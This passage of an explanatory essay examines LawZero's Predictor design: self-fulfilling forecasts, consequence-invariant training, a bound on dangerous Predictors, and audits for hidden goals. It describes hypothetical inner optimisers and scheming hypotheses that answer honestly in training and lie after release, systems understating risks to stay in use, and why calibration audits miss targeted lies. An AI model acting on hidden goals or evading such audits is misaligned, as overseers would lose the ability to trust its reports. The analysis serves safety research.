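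This protects much better against persuasive messages than against self-fulfilling forecasts. If the list for the first bank contains only 10%, 50% and 90%, the Brier loss is still lower for 10% and 90%, at about 0.15, than for 50%, at 0.25. Even if the oracle can only choose between two words, one of them can be enough to start a bank run. Armstrong and O'Rourke say that the worst questions are those where naming an unlikely possibility makes it likely. They recommend questions where the best answer stays the same whether or not people hear it, but people might need the oracle to identify those questions.

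The list also rules out most explanations and plans. To choose among 1,024 answers when only 32 messages are safe, the designers might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. Each half could be harmless on its own, but some of the 1,024 combinations might not be. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider this safe only if the designers can score the first oracle before they start the second, but half an answer is often impossible to check.

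Even so, an oracle that chooses from a short list can help with some questions that the counterfactual oracle handles badly. For example, a funder looking for promising research could fund two projects from a list, one picked by the oracle and one at random. The oracle's reward would depend on how much better its project turned out than the random one. But the funder would judge the results, so the oracle would gain by choosing projects that merely impress the funder.

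### Asking what each answer would cause

LawZero divides the work differently. The Predictor estimates what would happen after each possible answer, and the scaffold decides which answer to release. Bengio and colleagues write the Predictor's task as

Q(y | x, do(answer = q)),

the probability of y in context x if the system releases q. The "do" marks the answer as an intervention, something set from outside. This differs from learning that someone gave that answer. If a reporter hears that a well-informed analyst put the risk of a run at 90%, she may suspect that he has seen alarming accounts. If the scaffold asks what would happen if it printed 90%, the accounts are the same as before, and only the depositors' later behaviour changes. The Predictor therefore has to leave its beliefs about the past alone.

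For the first bank, a perfect Predictor would answer 0.1 + 0.8q for every q. Each of these questions has a definite posterior probability, so training doesn't require finding a self-consistent forecast. The scaffold could try every whole percentage from 0% to 100% as q and find that the Predictor's answer equals q only at 50%.

The method depends on predicting people's reactions accurately, and small errors can have large effects. If the Predictor estimates the response as 0.12 + 0.8q, which is two points too high, the scaffold will print 60%, and the real chance of a run will be 58%. The forecast is only two points off, but it has made a run eight points more likely than a forecast of 50% would have. Data on how people react to an oracle's forecasts will also be scarce at first. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small situations in which predictions affect outcomes and adding the results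 to the dataset.

The guardrail could also block the honest answer. Suppose the harmful event includes a bank run, and the risk without a forecast is 20%. Releasing a forecast of 50% would then increase the log-odds of harm by 1.4. That exceeds the threshold of 0.5 used for the toxin recipe, so a scaffold with the same threshold would release nothing. If depositors learned that the oracle refuses to answer only about fragile banks, a refusal could also start a run.

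When several forecasts are consistent, the scaffold has to choose between them by explicit criteria that outsiders can audit. The choice still steers the outcome, but it does so openly. Bengio and colleagues suggest a lower predicted risk of harm as one criterion. For the bank with three consistent forecasts, this would favour 10%, which seems sensible.

Whoever writes the criteria has considerable power over the outcome. The bank probably survives under one rule and probably fails under another, and the published forecast is accurate either way. In an election where forecasts affect turnout, "candidate A has a 70% chance" and "candidate B has a 70% chance" might each be accurate if published, and people would disagree about which result was less harmful. An audit can reveal the rule but can't make it neutral. Readers who see only the number wouldn't know that there had been a choice.

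If no forecast is consistent, Bengio and colleagues let the scaffold choose one that comes close. In the Covid example, the gap is smallest at exactly 50%. Policymakers act only above 50%, so they do nothing, the wave comes, and the forecast is off by 50 points. A forecast of 51% would be off by 51 points but would prevent the wave. Minimizing only the gap therefore leads to the worse outcome in exchange for one point of accuracy. A scaffold that also weighed harm would choose 51%, but it would then be deciding public health policy.

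### Forecasting each response separately

Policymakers can avoid the Covid problem by asking two questions: how likely is a large wave with social distancing, and how likely is one without it? The answers are 0% and 100%, and both stay true however people react to them. Boeken and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts like these and compare them to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's temperature projections for different emissions scenarios.

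Conditioning the forecast works if the condition covers every route by which the forecast affects the outcome. If the forecast frightens people into staying at home before the government acts, a forecast conditional only on government policy still affects the outcome. For the bank, the forecast affects the outcome through the decisions of thousands of depositors, and the probability of a run given all their withdrawals would be of little use because those withdrawals are the run.

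Scoring can also bring back the incentive to steer decisions. Suppose a manager must choose between two projects, one with a 50% chance of success and the other with a 25% chance. If the oracle reports both chances honestly, the manager chooses the first, and the expected Brier loss is 0.25. If it lowers its forecast for the first project to 20%, the manager chooses the second, and the expected loss is only about 0.19. The manager never tries the first project, so nobody discovers that its forecast was false.

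One remedy is to choose projects partly at random and give more weight to the results of rarely chosen ones. This tests every forecast eventually, but the manager must sometimes pick the worse project on purpose. Boeken and colleagues propose subtracting an estimate of the outcome's uncertainty from the loss, so that the system gains no advantage by making the outcome easier to predict. For yes-or-no outcomes, their estimate needs at least two results for each option under the same forecasts. That is feasible for routine loans, but not for a decision a government makes only once. Consequence-invariant training would avoid this particular incentive to make outcomes predictable.

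### Answering with a set

In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (2026), Heitzig, a researcher at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities fixed by a mathematical rule, so that it has no choice about what to report. He states that he produced the text with the help of the AI model Claude Opus 5 and takes full responsibility for it. The paper appears to be a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed.

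Heitzig asks that a self-consistent set of probabilities contain the probability that results from each way a reader might react to it, and nothing else. A reader might act on only part of the set, or ignore it. Requiring only that the set contain the probability that results from announcing it would not be enough, because the range from 0% to 100% always passes that test, and there may be no smallest set that does.

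For answers in the form of a range, the calculation starts from silence:

1. Ask what happens if the oracle gives no answer. For the first bank, the risk is 20%.
2. Ask what happens if it announces 20%. The risk is 26%, so the range becomes 20% to 26%.
3. Ask what happens if it announces this range or any part of it, and widen the range to include every result.
4. Repeat until the range stops growing.

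The upper end of the range rises from 26% to about 31%, then 35%, and approaches 50%, so the final answer is "between 20% and 50%". This assumes that any probability produced by announcing a range could also be produced by announcing a single value within it. If so, and if higher forecasts never make a run less likely, the range always extends from the risk without a forecast to the self-consistent forecast that repeated questioning would reach.

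The lattice in the title is the collection of possible answers, which are sets ordered by containment. A larger set allows more reactions, so enlarging the set never makes the procedure's result smaller. A theorem by Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski guarantees that any such procedure on this kind of lattice has a smallest set that it returns unchanged. Heitzig's oracle reports that set, so it doesn't have to choose between answers, even when no single forecast is consistent. If the forecast doesn't affect the outcome, the set contains only the ordinary probability.

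The drawback is imprecision. More data about the bank would not narrow the 20% to 50% range, because its width comes from the effect of the answer itself. In the Covid example, where silence leads to a wave, the range is 0% to 100%, which doesn't help policymakers. The answer can also be awkward to read if it is allowed to have gaps. In Heitzig's example, a startup's success depends partly on what investors hear, and the consistent forecasts are 10%, 80% and 90%. If the chance of success without a forecast is 40%, the smallest set runs from 10% to about 26%, with a few scattered values above that, and leaves out both 80% and 90%.

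Heitzig offers a variant that includes every consistent forecast, but for the startup it gives a range of 10% to 90%. Designers have to choose between a narrower answer that omits possibilities and a wider one that gives very little information. He describes this as a real modelling decision, though they would make it in advance rather than for each question.

Small changes in the estimates used in the calculation can also change the result substantially. For the bank with consistent forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90%, an estimated risk of 59% without a forecast gives a range of 10% to 59%, while an estimate of 61% gives a range of 61% to 90%. A two-point error or lie could turn a fairly reassuring answer into an alarming one. Such errors would be hard to find because people only see what happens after the answer the oracle gave. Heitzig lists estimating the effects of all the other answers as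 an open problem.

He presents the rule as a possible way for LawZero's scaffold to choose between consistent forecasts, but notes that the scaffold releases one answer, while his method returns a set. If the newspaper receives "10% to 90%" but wants a single figure for its headline, an editor will pick one, and depositors will react to that figure.

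## Training without creating hidden goals

Asking a Predictor what each possible forecast would cause is safe only if it has no preference among the results. A Predictor that favoured bank failures could skew its estimates of depositors' reactions by a few points, and the scaffold, following its published rules, would then pick a forecast that made a bank run more likely. Such a preference could appear without anyone building it in.

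### Where goals could come from

Today's language models can pick up goals by imitating people who have them. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that imitation could explain misbehaviour that doesn't help with the user's task, such as models breaking safety rules to protect other AIs.

Rewarding answers that human raters approve of can have the same effect. Raters often like flattery, and they can't object to something they haven't noticed, so a pleasing answer may earn more reward than a true one.

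Rewarding a system for completing tasks in the outside world also pushes it toward hidden goals. Staying in operation, learning about the world and gaining control over it help with almost any task, so Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), expects systems to pursue these goals without being asked. After training ends, a system keeps behaving as if it were still being rewarded.

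LawZero's design removes all of these pressures from the Predictor's training. Contextualization records a person's words as something that person said, no rater scores the answers, and the answers' effects don't influence training.

A goal could still form inside the network without any reward for it, as Evan Hubinger and colleagues described in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). Training searches for a network that performs well, and a network can perform well by containing an inner optimiser, a search process with its own aim. That aim only has to agree with the training objective on the training data. Natural selection, for example, favoured people who left many descendants, but it produced people who want sex even when they use contraception to avoid having children.

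Even perfect training might not prevent hidden goals, because the posterior could include a hypothesis whose predictions are chosen by a scheming agent. Some priors give weight to every possible computer program, with more weight for shorter ones. In a 2016 essay, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that some short programs simulate whole universes, in which intelligent beings could evolve. If those beings worked out that somebody was making decisions with such a prior, they could make their program's output match the data until a decision they cared about came up. Correct Bayesian reasoning would give their program weight because its output had matched the data.

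*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) describes a less exotic version of this problem. If somebody asks a language model to predict a brilliant research paper from ten years in the future, the most likely author might be an AI, possibly a deceptive one. An accurate model would then write what that AI would write. LawZero's Predictor should avoid most of this problem, because people would ask it whether a statement is true. If a deceptive AI wrote "this reactor is safe", the Predictor would only have evidence that an unreliable source had made that claim.

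### What training may use

According to Fornasiere and colleagues, neither end of the training process contains a goal. The network starts with random weights, and chance is unlikely to produce the many coordinated choices that a lasting goal requires. At the other end is the posterior, which has no stake in its own answers. The danger is that the network picks up a goal on the way. Consequence-invariance, the rule that training must never favour a Predictor because of what releasing its answers would bring about, is meant to prevent this:

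| Developers may not | Developers may |
| --- | --- |
| Reward or penalise the Predictor for what happened after people used its answers | Train it to predict what would happen if people used them |
| Keep the saved version that made the smallest errors after release | Keep the version that best fits the fixed dataset |
| Favour versions whose answers they expect to do good | Give extra weight to accuracy on questions about harm |

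The ban applies even when the outcome is good. If developers rewarded the Predictor whenever hospital deaths fell, they would teach it to choose answers for their effects. An exaggerated risk estimate that frightened a surgeon out of a dangerous operation could then score better than an accurate one.

Bengio and colleagues sketch a training loss that would follow the rule. One part covers beliefs about the past, such as whether a drug damaged trial patients' livers, and the other covers predictions about the future, such as what would happen if a hospital bought the drug. The code lets the beliefs shape the predictions but blocks corrections in the other direction, so the network can't revise its belief about the trial because of the predictions that follow from it. Bengio and colleagues have not yet shown that this construction satisfies their formal definition of consequence-invariance.

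### Neutrality as a symmetry

The formal definition treats neutrality as a symmetry. Call a complete history of everything, past and future, a world. A shuffle, written σ, exchanges worlds for one another under two conditions: no world's past changes, and every event has the same prior probability as the event that replaces it. The simplest shuffle swaps heads and tails for a fair coin that nobody has tossed yet. A Predictor is consequence-invariant if

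Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

for every shuffle and every question. For the coin, this means that it gives heads and tails the same probability, whatever it knows about the past.

The posterior P_n has this property. A shuffle doesn't change the training records, which belong to the past, or any prior probabilities, so Bayes' rule gives the same result before and after. A half-trained network will usually violate the condition because of ordinary asymmetric errors. Bengio and colleagues therefore apply the condition to the training process instead. A Predictor and its shuffled version must have the same loss, and any update to one must be exactly as likely as the matching update to the other.

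Their main example is the number that moves up or down by one at each step, where the announced chance of an upward move becomes the real chance as long as it is between 25% and 75%. One shuffle swaps up and down. It reverses the random bits behind each move and replaces every announced probability q with 1 − q. A consequence-invariant Predictor must then satisfy

Q(up | the number is z) = 1 − Q(up | the number is −z).

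The condition requires the probabilities announced at +5 and −5 to add up to 100%. To steer the number to +10, a Predictor would announce 75% at both, which adds up to 150%, so the condition rules this out. The exception is steering the number to zero, where the Predictor would announce 25% at +5 and 75% at −5. These add up to 100%, so the condition allows it.

The exception disappears if the numbers form a circle, like the hours on a clock, and the starting point is chosen at random after release. With this extra symmetry, every rotation of the circle is also a shuffle. The Predictor can't treat any position as special, so it can't steer towards one.

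The same example shows why rewarding outcomes breaks the rule. Under the definition, two equally accurate Predictors that are mirror images, one pulling the number up and the other pulling it down, must have the same loss. If developers rewarded high numbers, the Predictor that pulls upward would have the lower loss.

The events that worry people are much less symmetrical than a number line. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the operators shut the Predictor down next year. No shuffle can swap this with the 70% chance that they leave it on, because the probabilities differ. A shuffle could swap the shutdown with some other collection of futures that together have a 30% chance, but the condition only has an effect if the Predictor can answer questions about that collection, which may have no short description. Bengio and colleagues call this a critical caveat but do not analyse it. Their number-line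 example also assumes that the prior treats every possible announcement as equally likely.

They acknowledge that outsiders could hardly test the condition by looking at a system's answers, and they leave its exact relationship to the plain-language rule for future work. That rule is currently more useful for safety because developers can follow it and auditors can check the training code. But it forbids only deliberate signals, so it can't guarantee that a network trained without them has no goals.

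### The safety theorem

To cover goals that arise by accident, Bengio and colleagues prove a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. They call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would increase the log-odds of harm by a total that exceeds the limit A_safe. They measure this increase with the posterior P_n because nobody knows the true probabilities.

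They sort all possible Predictors into bands with roughly equal training loss. Two quantities then matter:

- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the weights are random.
- C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share, in any band and at any step.

The theorem states that, at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

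Here is an example with invented numbers and a C_bad of 50:

| Loss | Dangerous share before training | Highest share that C_bad allows | Chance that training is now in this band |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 1 in a million | 50 in a million | 10% |
| Medium | 4 in a million | 200 in a million | 30% |
| Low | 2 in a million | 100 in a million | 60% |

The probability of a dangerous Predictor is the average of the third column, weighted by the fourth, so it is at most 125 in a million. R_shell is the largest value in the second column, 4 in a million, so the theorem gives a limit of 50 × 4, or 200 in a million. The theorem holds because no band's probability can exceed C_bad × R_shell, and an average can't exceed the largest number it includes.

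The proof would also hold for a chatbot trained to flatter people, but C_bad would probably be enormous. If R_shell were one in a million and C_bad were ten million, the theorem's upper bound on a probability would be 10, which rules nothing out. The reassurance therefore depends on the claim that both quantities are small, and Bengio and colleagues concede that nobody can compute either of them directly. In January 2026, six months before they published the theorem, Bengio told Fortune (2026) that he was "very confident" that AI systems without hidden goals were possible. The proof can't justify that confidence without separate evidence about the two quantities.

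The argument for a small R_shell starts from the idea that a random network would hardly ever carry out a complicated harmful plan. This is convincing for the high-loss band, which contains nearly all random networks, but R_shell also covers the low-loss band. To sample that band, we would have to draw random weights until a network was as accurate as a fully trained Predictor, which would take far longer than the age of the universe. Nobody knows how such networks would work inside, or how many would contain an inner optimiser.

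Bengio and colleagues argue that C_bad should be small because no training signal favours the dangerous Predictors. However, training does favour other properties, such as fitting the data with a compact and general method. If networks with those properties were also more likely to have goals, training would unintentionally multiply the share of dangerous Predictors. Requiring C_bad to be small means assuming that this effect is limited.

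A simpler result doesn't need this assumption. With unlimited computing, the Predictor matches P_n, so it is safe if P_n is safe behind the same guardrail. The theorem is meant for the long period before the Predictor matches P_n, when it is only partly trained and could be both capable and wrong.

### Why dangerous Predictors might be rare

An appendix to the paper supports the assumption of rarity with geometry. Suppose the training loss is the sum of the squared errors on d questions. If each question is a direction in space, all the Predictors with a given loss lie on a sphere around P_n. Suppose also that a harmful plan depends on errors on only m of the questions. For a random point on the sphere, those questions account for an average share b = m/d of the total squared error. If the plan needs a larger share, v, the proportion of Predictors that reach it is at most

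exp(−(d/2) × [v ln(v/b) + (1 − v) ln((1 − v)/(1 − b))]).

With a million questions, of which 10,000 matter to the plan, b is 1%. If the plan requires 2% of the error to fall on those questions, the bound is about 10⁻⁸⁵⁰. Over so many questions, random variation almost never doubles a 1% share.

Bengio and colleagues list three corrections that weaken the bound. The initial weights may favour dangerous patterns, many different patterns may lead to harm, and features that affect training, such as gradient size, may happen to be associated with danger. They expect the number of patterns and the effect of training to depend on m, the number of coordinated errors, and not on the much larger d.

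In this example, that might not be small enough. The bound of 10⁻⁸⁵⁰ is e raised to about −1,957. If the corrections were just 0.2 for each of the 10,000 coordinated errors, they would add 2,000 to the exponent, and the bound would be useless. If the plan needed half of all the error to fall on those questions, the exponent would be about −807,000, and such corrections would hardly matter. The argument is therefore strongest for a Predictor that is otherwise nearly perfect, because 10,000 serious errors would make up much of its total error.

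The loss must also penalise the dangerous errors. Suppose it penalises errors on the 10,000 questions only a hundredth as much as errors elsewhere. A typical Predictor with the same loss would then have about half of its squared error on those questions, and almost every Predictor would exceed the 2% threshold. This is one reason training must give significant weight to questions about harm.

### Ten thousand errors with one cause

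Bengio and colleagues illustrate the rarity of dangerous Predictors with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. The harmful event is severe psychological harm to 100 users who were healthy at first. Each of them becomes more vulnerable through 100 replies that the guardrail should have blocked, so the guardrail has to make 10,000 errors in the same direction. If 1% of Predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all of them is

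0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

Now suppose that the errors have a common cause. The guardrail might have wrongly learned that people who say they feel better are better. It would then clear every reply from a chatbot that flatters its users into saying they feel better. If one Predictor in 1,000 has learned this, then at least one in 1,000 makes all 10,000 errors. We can adjust the error rate among the others to keep the error rate on any single reply at 1%. In the extreme case, 1% of Predictors make every error and the rest make none, so the share of dangerous Predictors is 1%. A 1% error rate on single replies is therefore compatible with any share of dangerous Predictors from almost zero up to 1%.

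Bengio and colleagues state that the 1% figure is only illustrative and that their theorem doesn't assume independence, because they define R_shell as the actual share of dangerous Predictors. This objection therefore doesn't apply to the theorem, but the example is also no evidence that R_shell is small.

Shared causes are also normal in a neural network, since the same weights produce every answer. LawZero's design depends on them because a single factual latent, such as whether a compound dissolves in water, is supposed to govern the answers to thousands of related questions. This should make the Predictor more accurate when the latent is right, but an error in the latent should make thousands of answers wrong at once.

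The paper's answer to the worry about shared misunderstandings is that a false belief would usually conflict with other evidence, and training would penalise the conflict. In this example, clinical records of people who said they felt fine shortly before a crisis would be evidence against the belief. This answer is reasonable where such records exist. If the data supported the false belief, the error would be in P_n, and the theorem wouldn't classify the guardrail as dangerous.

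### Whether a good predictor has to be an agent

Critics of the 2025 proposal objected that it distinguished too sharply between agents and predictors. A program that rates chess moves by quality is a classifier, but it becomes a chess player, without any change to the program itself, as soon as somebody plays the move it rates highest.

A more useful test is whether the answers depend on how people will use them. Suppose a hospital plans to close a ward if the Predictor puts the risk of an outbreak above 5%. A system with a hidden goal of closing the ward would report 6%. If the hospital reversed its rule and closed the ward only when the reported risk was below 5%, that system would report 4%. An honest Predictor would give the same answer under both rules, assuming that closing the ward doesn't change the risk in question. The critics are right that people can build an agent out of an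 honest Predictor, but the difference between these two systems is still important.

It is hard to know whether training a predictor will produce a system with hidden goals. *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* argues that the model that best predicts the data is likely to be a consequentialist, a system that chooses actions for their effects, because such systems are more general than a collection of rules of thumb. Prediction can require planning. To predict a grandmaster's next move, for example, a network probably has to search through possible moves much as she does. In principle, the network could use this ability only to model other people's plans, but it would already have the machinery for pursuing a goal.

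One objection to this argument is that developers fit predictors to past observations, so a network cannot lower its loss by influencing the future. If the posterior is 30% and an inner optimiser reports 20% to further its goal, the expected Brier loss rises by 0.01, and no reward offsets the increase. Training should gradually remove whatever part of the network caused the error. This objection is strong when the goal leads to errors during training, but much weaker when an inner optimiser answers accurately throughout training and starts to distort its answers only after release.

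Bengio and colleagues reply that a harmful plan requires a coordinated pattern of wrong answers about risk, and that their theorem limits how often such patterns occur, whether the errors come from an inner optimiser or from ordinary mistakes. The training objective is also supposed to compare Q with P_n on every possible question, including questions about the future, so a Predictor that would lie after release would have a higher loss during training.

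With such an objective, waiting until release wouldn't help an inner optimiser. But nobody has built such an objective, and any real training run will include only a sample of the possible questions. If the network could recognise questions from real users, its answers in training might be poor evidence of how it would answer them. Bengio and colleagues themselves cite evidence that current models can detect when researchers are evaluating them. The critics have the stronger argument until LawZero can show that training covers the questions on which an inner optimiser would benefit from lying.

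Researchers also disagree about how much the choice of training signal reduces the risk. Training a system for years to raise a company's share price would almost certainly produce an agent. Today's language models learn from shorter tasks with less contact with the world, and a Predictor trained on fixed data would have no contact. The risk seems to fall from each of these cases to the next. However, if agency makes learning more efficient, a Predictor might need a larger network and more training to reach the same ability, which could bring back some of the risk. No published experiment has measured the net effect.

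### A model of the world that includes itself

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues described the Scientist AI as having no situational awareness, meaning no knowledge of its own position in the world. Critics doubted that a system could understand the world in detail without knowing about itself. The Predictor's training records would probably mention LawZero, its computers and the plans for using the system.

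The 2026 design no longer depends on such ignorance. The Predictor has to forecast the effects of its own released answers, so it needs a model of how people use them. Bengio and colleagues argue that this is safe because those effects never feed back into its training. They add that the Predictor keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder for it to carry out a plan over many answers.

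Knowing about itself doesn't give a system a reason to protect itself, so the first part of the reply is correct but limited. The lack of memory offers less protection. It would make it difficult to carry out a plan in which one answer builds on another, but a fixed rule, such as "understate the risk of anything that keeps this system in use", needs no memory. The same network answers every question, so it could apply the rule whenever it could tell from the question which answer would help keep it in use. Self-knowledge would make it easier to tell.

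### When the posterior is the problem

The 2024 guardrail bounds require the true theory to be among the candidates. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* argues that checking this would take the kind of knowledge about the world that the guarantee was supposed to make unnecessary. The essay finds the same circularity in the wider proposal's claim that a fixed training objective, independent of the real world, keeps the system free of goals.

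The 2026 paper has a partial answer. Its candidates include every causal model expressible as a computer program, so the true theory should be among them if the world follows computable laws. That makes the assumption more plausible, but a true theory with almost no weight would contribute little to any warning. The paper also replaces a general claim about goals with an explicit assumption that dangerous Predictors are rare. This is an improvement, because researchers could refute the assumption by finding many dangerous Predictors in one loss band. The argument is still circular, though, because showing that C_bad is small would require knowing what training does to goals inside the network.

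A list of every possible program also includes Christiano's simulated universes. Bengio and colleagues argue that P_n can contain models of malicious agents without being a malicious agent, just as a detective can understand a murderer. If such an explanation dominated the posterior, they expect people to discover it by asking the Predictor how it explains the data. They also expect such an explanation to make the guardrail more cautious, because a model that includes a malicious agent should predict the harm the agent would do.

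This works for hypotheses about a malicious agent in our world, such as a fraudster who runs a drug trial. But in Christiano's scenario, the agent chooses what the hypothesis predicts, and would make it predict that a dangerous action is safe. Averaging over hypotheses still gives some protection. Suppose an honest hypothesis puts the risk of an action at 30%, a scheming one puts it at 0.1%, and both put the risk at 0.1% if the scaffold blocks the action. With a guardrail threshold of 0.5, the scaffold allows the action only if the scheming hypothesis has more than about 99.8% of the weight.

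This could happen easily under a prior that favours short descriptions. If both hypotheses fit the data equally well and the scheming one is ten bits shorter, it gets about 99.9% of the weight. Nobody knows which would be shorter. A program that simulates a universe and finds the right beings in it might need a very long description, but the honest hypothesis also has to describe our world and pick out the data. The design also requires future events to follow the same causal mechanisms as past ones. This may make a sudden change of behaviour harder to express, though a single mechanism could include a rule for when to lie.

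The safety theorem gives no protection here, because it uses P_n to measure danger. If a scheming hypothesis dominated the posterior, a Predictor that matched P_n perfectly would have zero training loss, and the theorem would use the schemer's own estimates to measure the harm the Predictor caused.

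## Testing a finished system for hidden goals and hidden knowledge

A Predictor with a hidden goal could have an excellent calibration record, because it only has to lie where lying serves that goal. For example, an oracle might answer 100,000 questions and give a probability of 1% in 20,000 of those answers. Suppose ten of the 20,000 are lies about dangers that turn out to be real. The other 19,990 are honest, so about 200 of the events they describe also happen. That makes 210 events in 20,000, or 1.05%, which is 0.05 percentage points above the stated probability. Since this gap affects a fifth of all answers, the ten lies raise the oracle's calibration error from 0 to 0.0001 if it is otherwise perfectly calibrated. Chance alone would typically move the count of 200 by about 14 in either direction, which is more than the ten that the lies add.

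Checking individual answers at random is not much better. A sample of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of including a lie, and an auditor who found it would see only one bad forecast. Auditors could concentrate on questions about harm, but many of those never get a definite answer. Models may also recognise tests and behave differently in them. Researchers therefore want to know how a system reaches its answers as well as how often they are right.

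### Reporting what people would believe

In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described a problem they called eliciting latent knowledge. Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A model predicts what the security camera will show after each possible action, and the system picks actions whose predicted footage looks good. The best-looking footage might come from a plan in which a thief takes the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the camera. To predict that footage, the model probably has to represent the theft somewhere in its network, but the owner sees only footage that appears to show the diamond in place.

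Training the model to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", using cases where people know the answer, may not solve this problem because two very different systems would do equally well. A "direct translator" reports what the model represents internally, while a "human simulator" predicts and reports what a person watching the footage would conclude. Their answers differ only when the footage fools people, and nobody can label those cases correctly for training.

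In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove two theorems about this. Suppose an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or faulty, and a system earns a point whenever it agrees with her. If she misses a certain kind of bug during training, and the pattern is learnable, an honest system loses points on those bugs, so any system with the highest possible score must be simulating her. If she makes no mistakes in training but would make some on harder code, the honest system and the simulator both get the highest possible score, and training that doesn't favor one equally capable system over another may produce either.

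Friedl and colleagues say that their results also apply to the Scientist AI. The second theorem shows that a simulator is possible, but not how likely it is. In theory, the theorem would not apply to LawZero's planned objective, which has a unique minimum, so training would favor one of the two systems over the other. But any real objective will have to rely on records that people made. Where those records are mostly testimony, as in the example of the minister and the leak, the network could still learn the simulator's answer. Ward is also an author of LawZero's July paper, which describes the problem as only partly solved.

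*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) suggests training a language model with evaluators of varying quality, telling it how good each one is, and then asking at deployment for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. This could work if the model learns what better evaluators have in common. But no ideal evaluator appears in training, so developers can't check whether the model has extended the pattern correctly.

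Models can use knowledge that they deny having. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) describes an experiment in which Cywiński and colleagues trained language models to use a secret, such as the user's gender, while claiming not to know it.

### Explanations that have to earn their place

LawZero partly addresses this by having the system put its knowledge into the Explainer's latent statements, whose probabilities must support the final probability. If the system relies on something it can put into words, even a theory about a scheming agent, Bengio and colleagues expect it to appear in a sample of explanations, where auditors can read it.

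An auditor can test an explanation by adding to it. Say a guardrail puts the risk of a new water-treatment plan at 2%. Its explanation contains one latent statement, that the filter works as specified. The Predictor gives this statement 90%, and puts the risk at 1% if it is true and 11% if it is false:

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11% = 2%.

The explanation supports the answer, so it passes. The auditor then asks about something the Explainer left out, whether the supplier falsified its test results. If the Predictor gives this a probability of 30%, with a risk of 20% if it is true and 1% if it is false, the overall risk should be

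0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 1% = 6.7%.

This contradicts the original 2%. To avoid the contradiction, the Predictor would have to lower the probability of falsified results to about 5% and keep that figure consistent with its answers about the supplier's staff, finances and earlier contracts. Each further question makes the false answers harder to keep consistent. Still, the auditor has to think of the right question, and a single distorted belief in the network could produce all the false answers.

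An honest but half-trained network will contain plenty of contradictions, so contradictions alone don't prove that a system has a goal. They are more suspicious if they tend to favour the same outcome. If ordinary errors are equally likely to go either way, the chance that 20 independent contradictions all favour keeping the system in use is about one in a million. An auditor who tried thousands of possible goals on the same 20 contradictions would need stronger evidence.

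Bengio and colleagues propose inspecting explanations and comparing related answers, but report no such tests. The closest results come from the written reasoning of language models. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. These rates are discouraging, but the models' training didn't require their stated reasons to account for the answer, as LawZero's design would. That requirement applies only to the design's slower answers, because its quick estimates come with no explanation to test.

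### Knowledge that never reaches words

LawZero admits that some of the Predictor's beliefs might not be expressible as statements. The network might also make deductions in its hidden layers that don't appear in its answers, and could still meet the definition of epistemic caution. Bengio and colleagues worry most about an inner optimiser that gives coherent explanations while distorting the answers that matter for safety. They rely on the safety theorem to address this, but the theorem assumes that such systems are rare.

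Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measured how much of a language model's internal activity is available for it to talk about. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. At each layer, the model's activations form a long list of numbers, h. The researchers calculated how small changes in those numbers affect the final layer, both at once and later in the text, and averaged the results over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix, J. A second matrix, W, converts the final layer into scores for words. Apart from some rescaling,

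W × J × h

gives a score for every word in the vocabulary. The top words are those that the activations would generally lead the model to say, even if it doesn't say them this time.

Typically about 25 of these words were active at once, and they never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the activations. Within the representation of a single concept, the median share was 6% to 7%. This small part controlled what the model could report. In one experiment, the researchers asked the model to pick something, such as a sport, and name it. When they swapped the reportable part of one concept for that of another, the new concept reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped everything else about the concept.

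Much of the remaining 90% of the model handles grammar and bookkeeping, and the method misses concepts that take more than one vocabulary item to name, so the 90% shouldn't be read as all secret beliefs. But useful information can stay outside the reportable part. When the model continued a story set in the past, it used the right tense, although "past" never appeared among the top words. The word did appear when the researchers asked when the story took place. This is encouraging for LawZero because it suggests that a direct question can bring unspoken information into words.

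Suppressing the reportable part ruined the model's multi-step reasoning but barely affected tasks such as answering multiple-choice questions and judging whether a text is positive or negative. The Predictor's quick estimate of a risk seems closer to these tasks, so it might draw on information that no explanation would contain.

### Probes for truth and deception

A probe is a simple classifier that uses a network's activations instead of its stated answer. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues trained one without labelling any statements as true or false. They gave language models pairs of opposite statements and looked for a direction in the activations along which the two statements' scores summed to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. On average, the probe was about 4% more accurate than the models' own answers.

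But other things besides truth behave this way. When Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues added a character's opinion to each prompt in 2023, similar probes often tracked the opinion instead of the truth. A probe that does this has the same fault as the human simulator. Training on labelled statements doesn't fully solve the problem, because people supply the labels. A probe trained on medical textbooks written before ulcer-causing bacteria were discovered might learn to detect what doctors believed.

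In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues tested probes on models they had trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. The models separated true statements from false ones much better without "Bob" in the prompt than with it. The best probe recovered 89% of that difference from the activations, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train it. The middle layers often still contained the right answer when the model's output was wrong.

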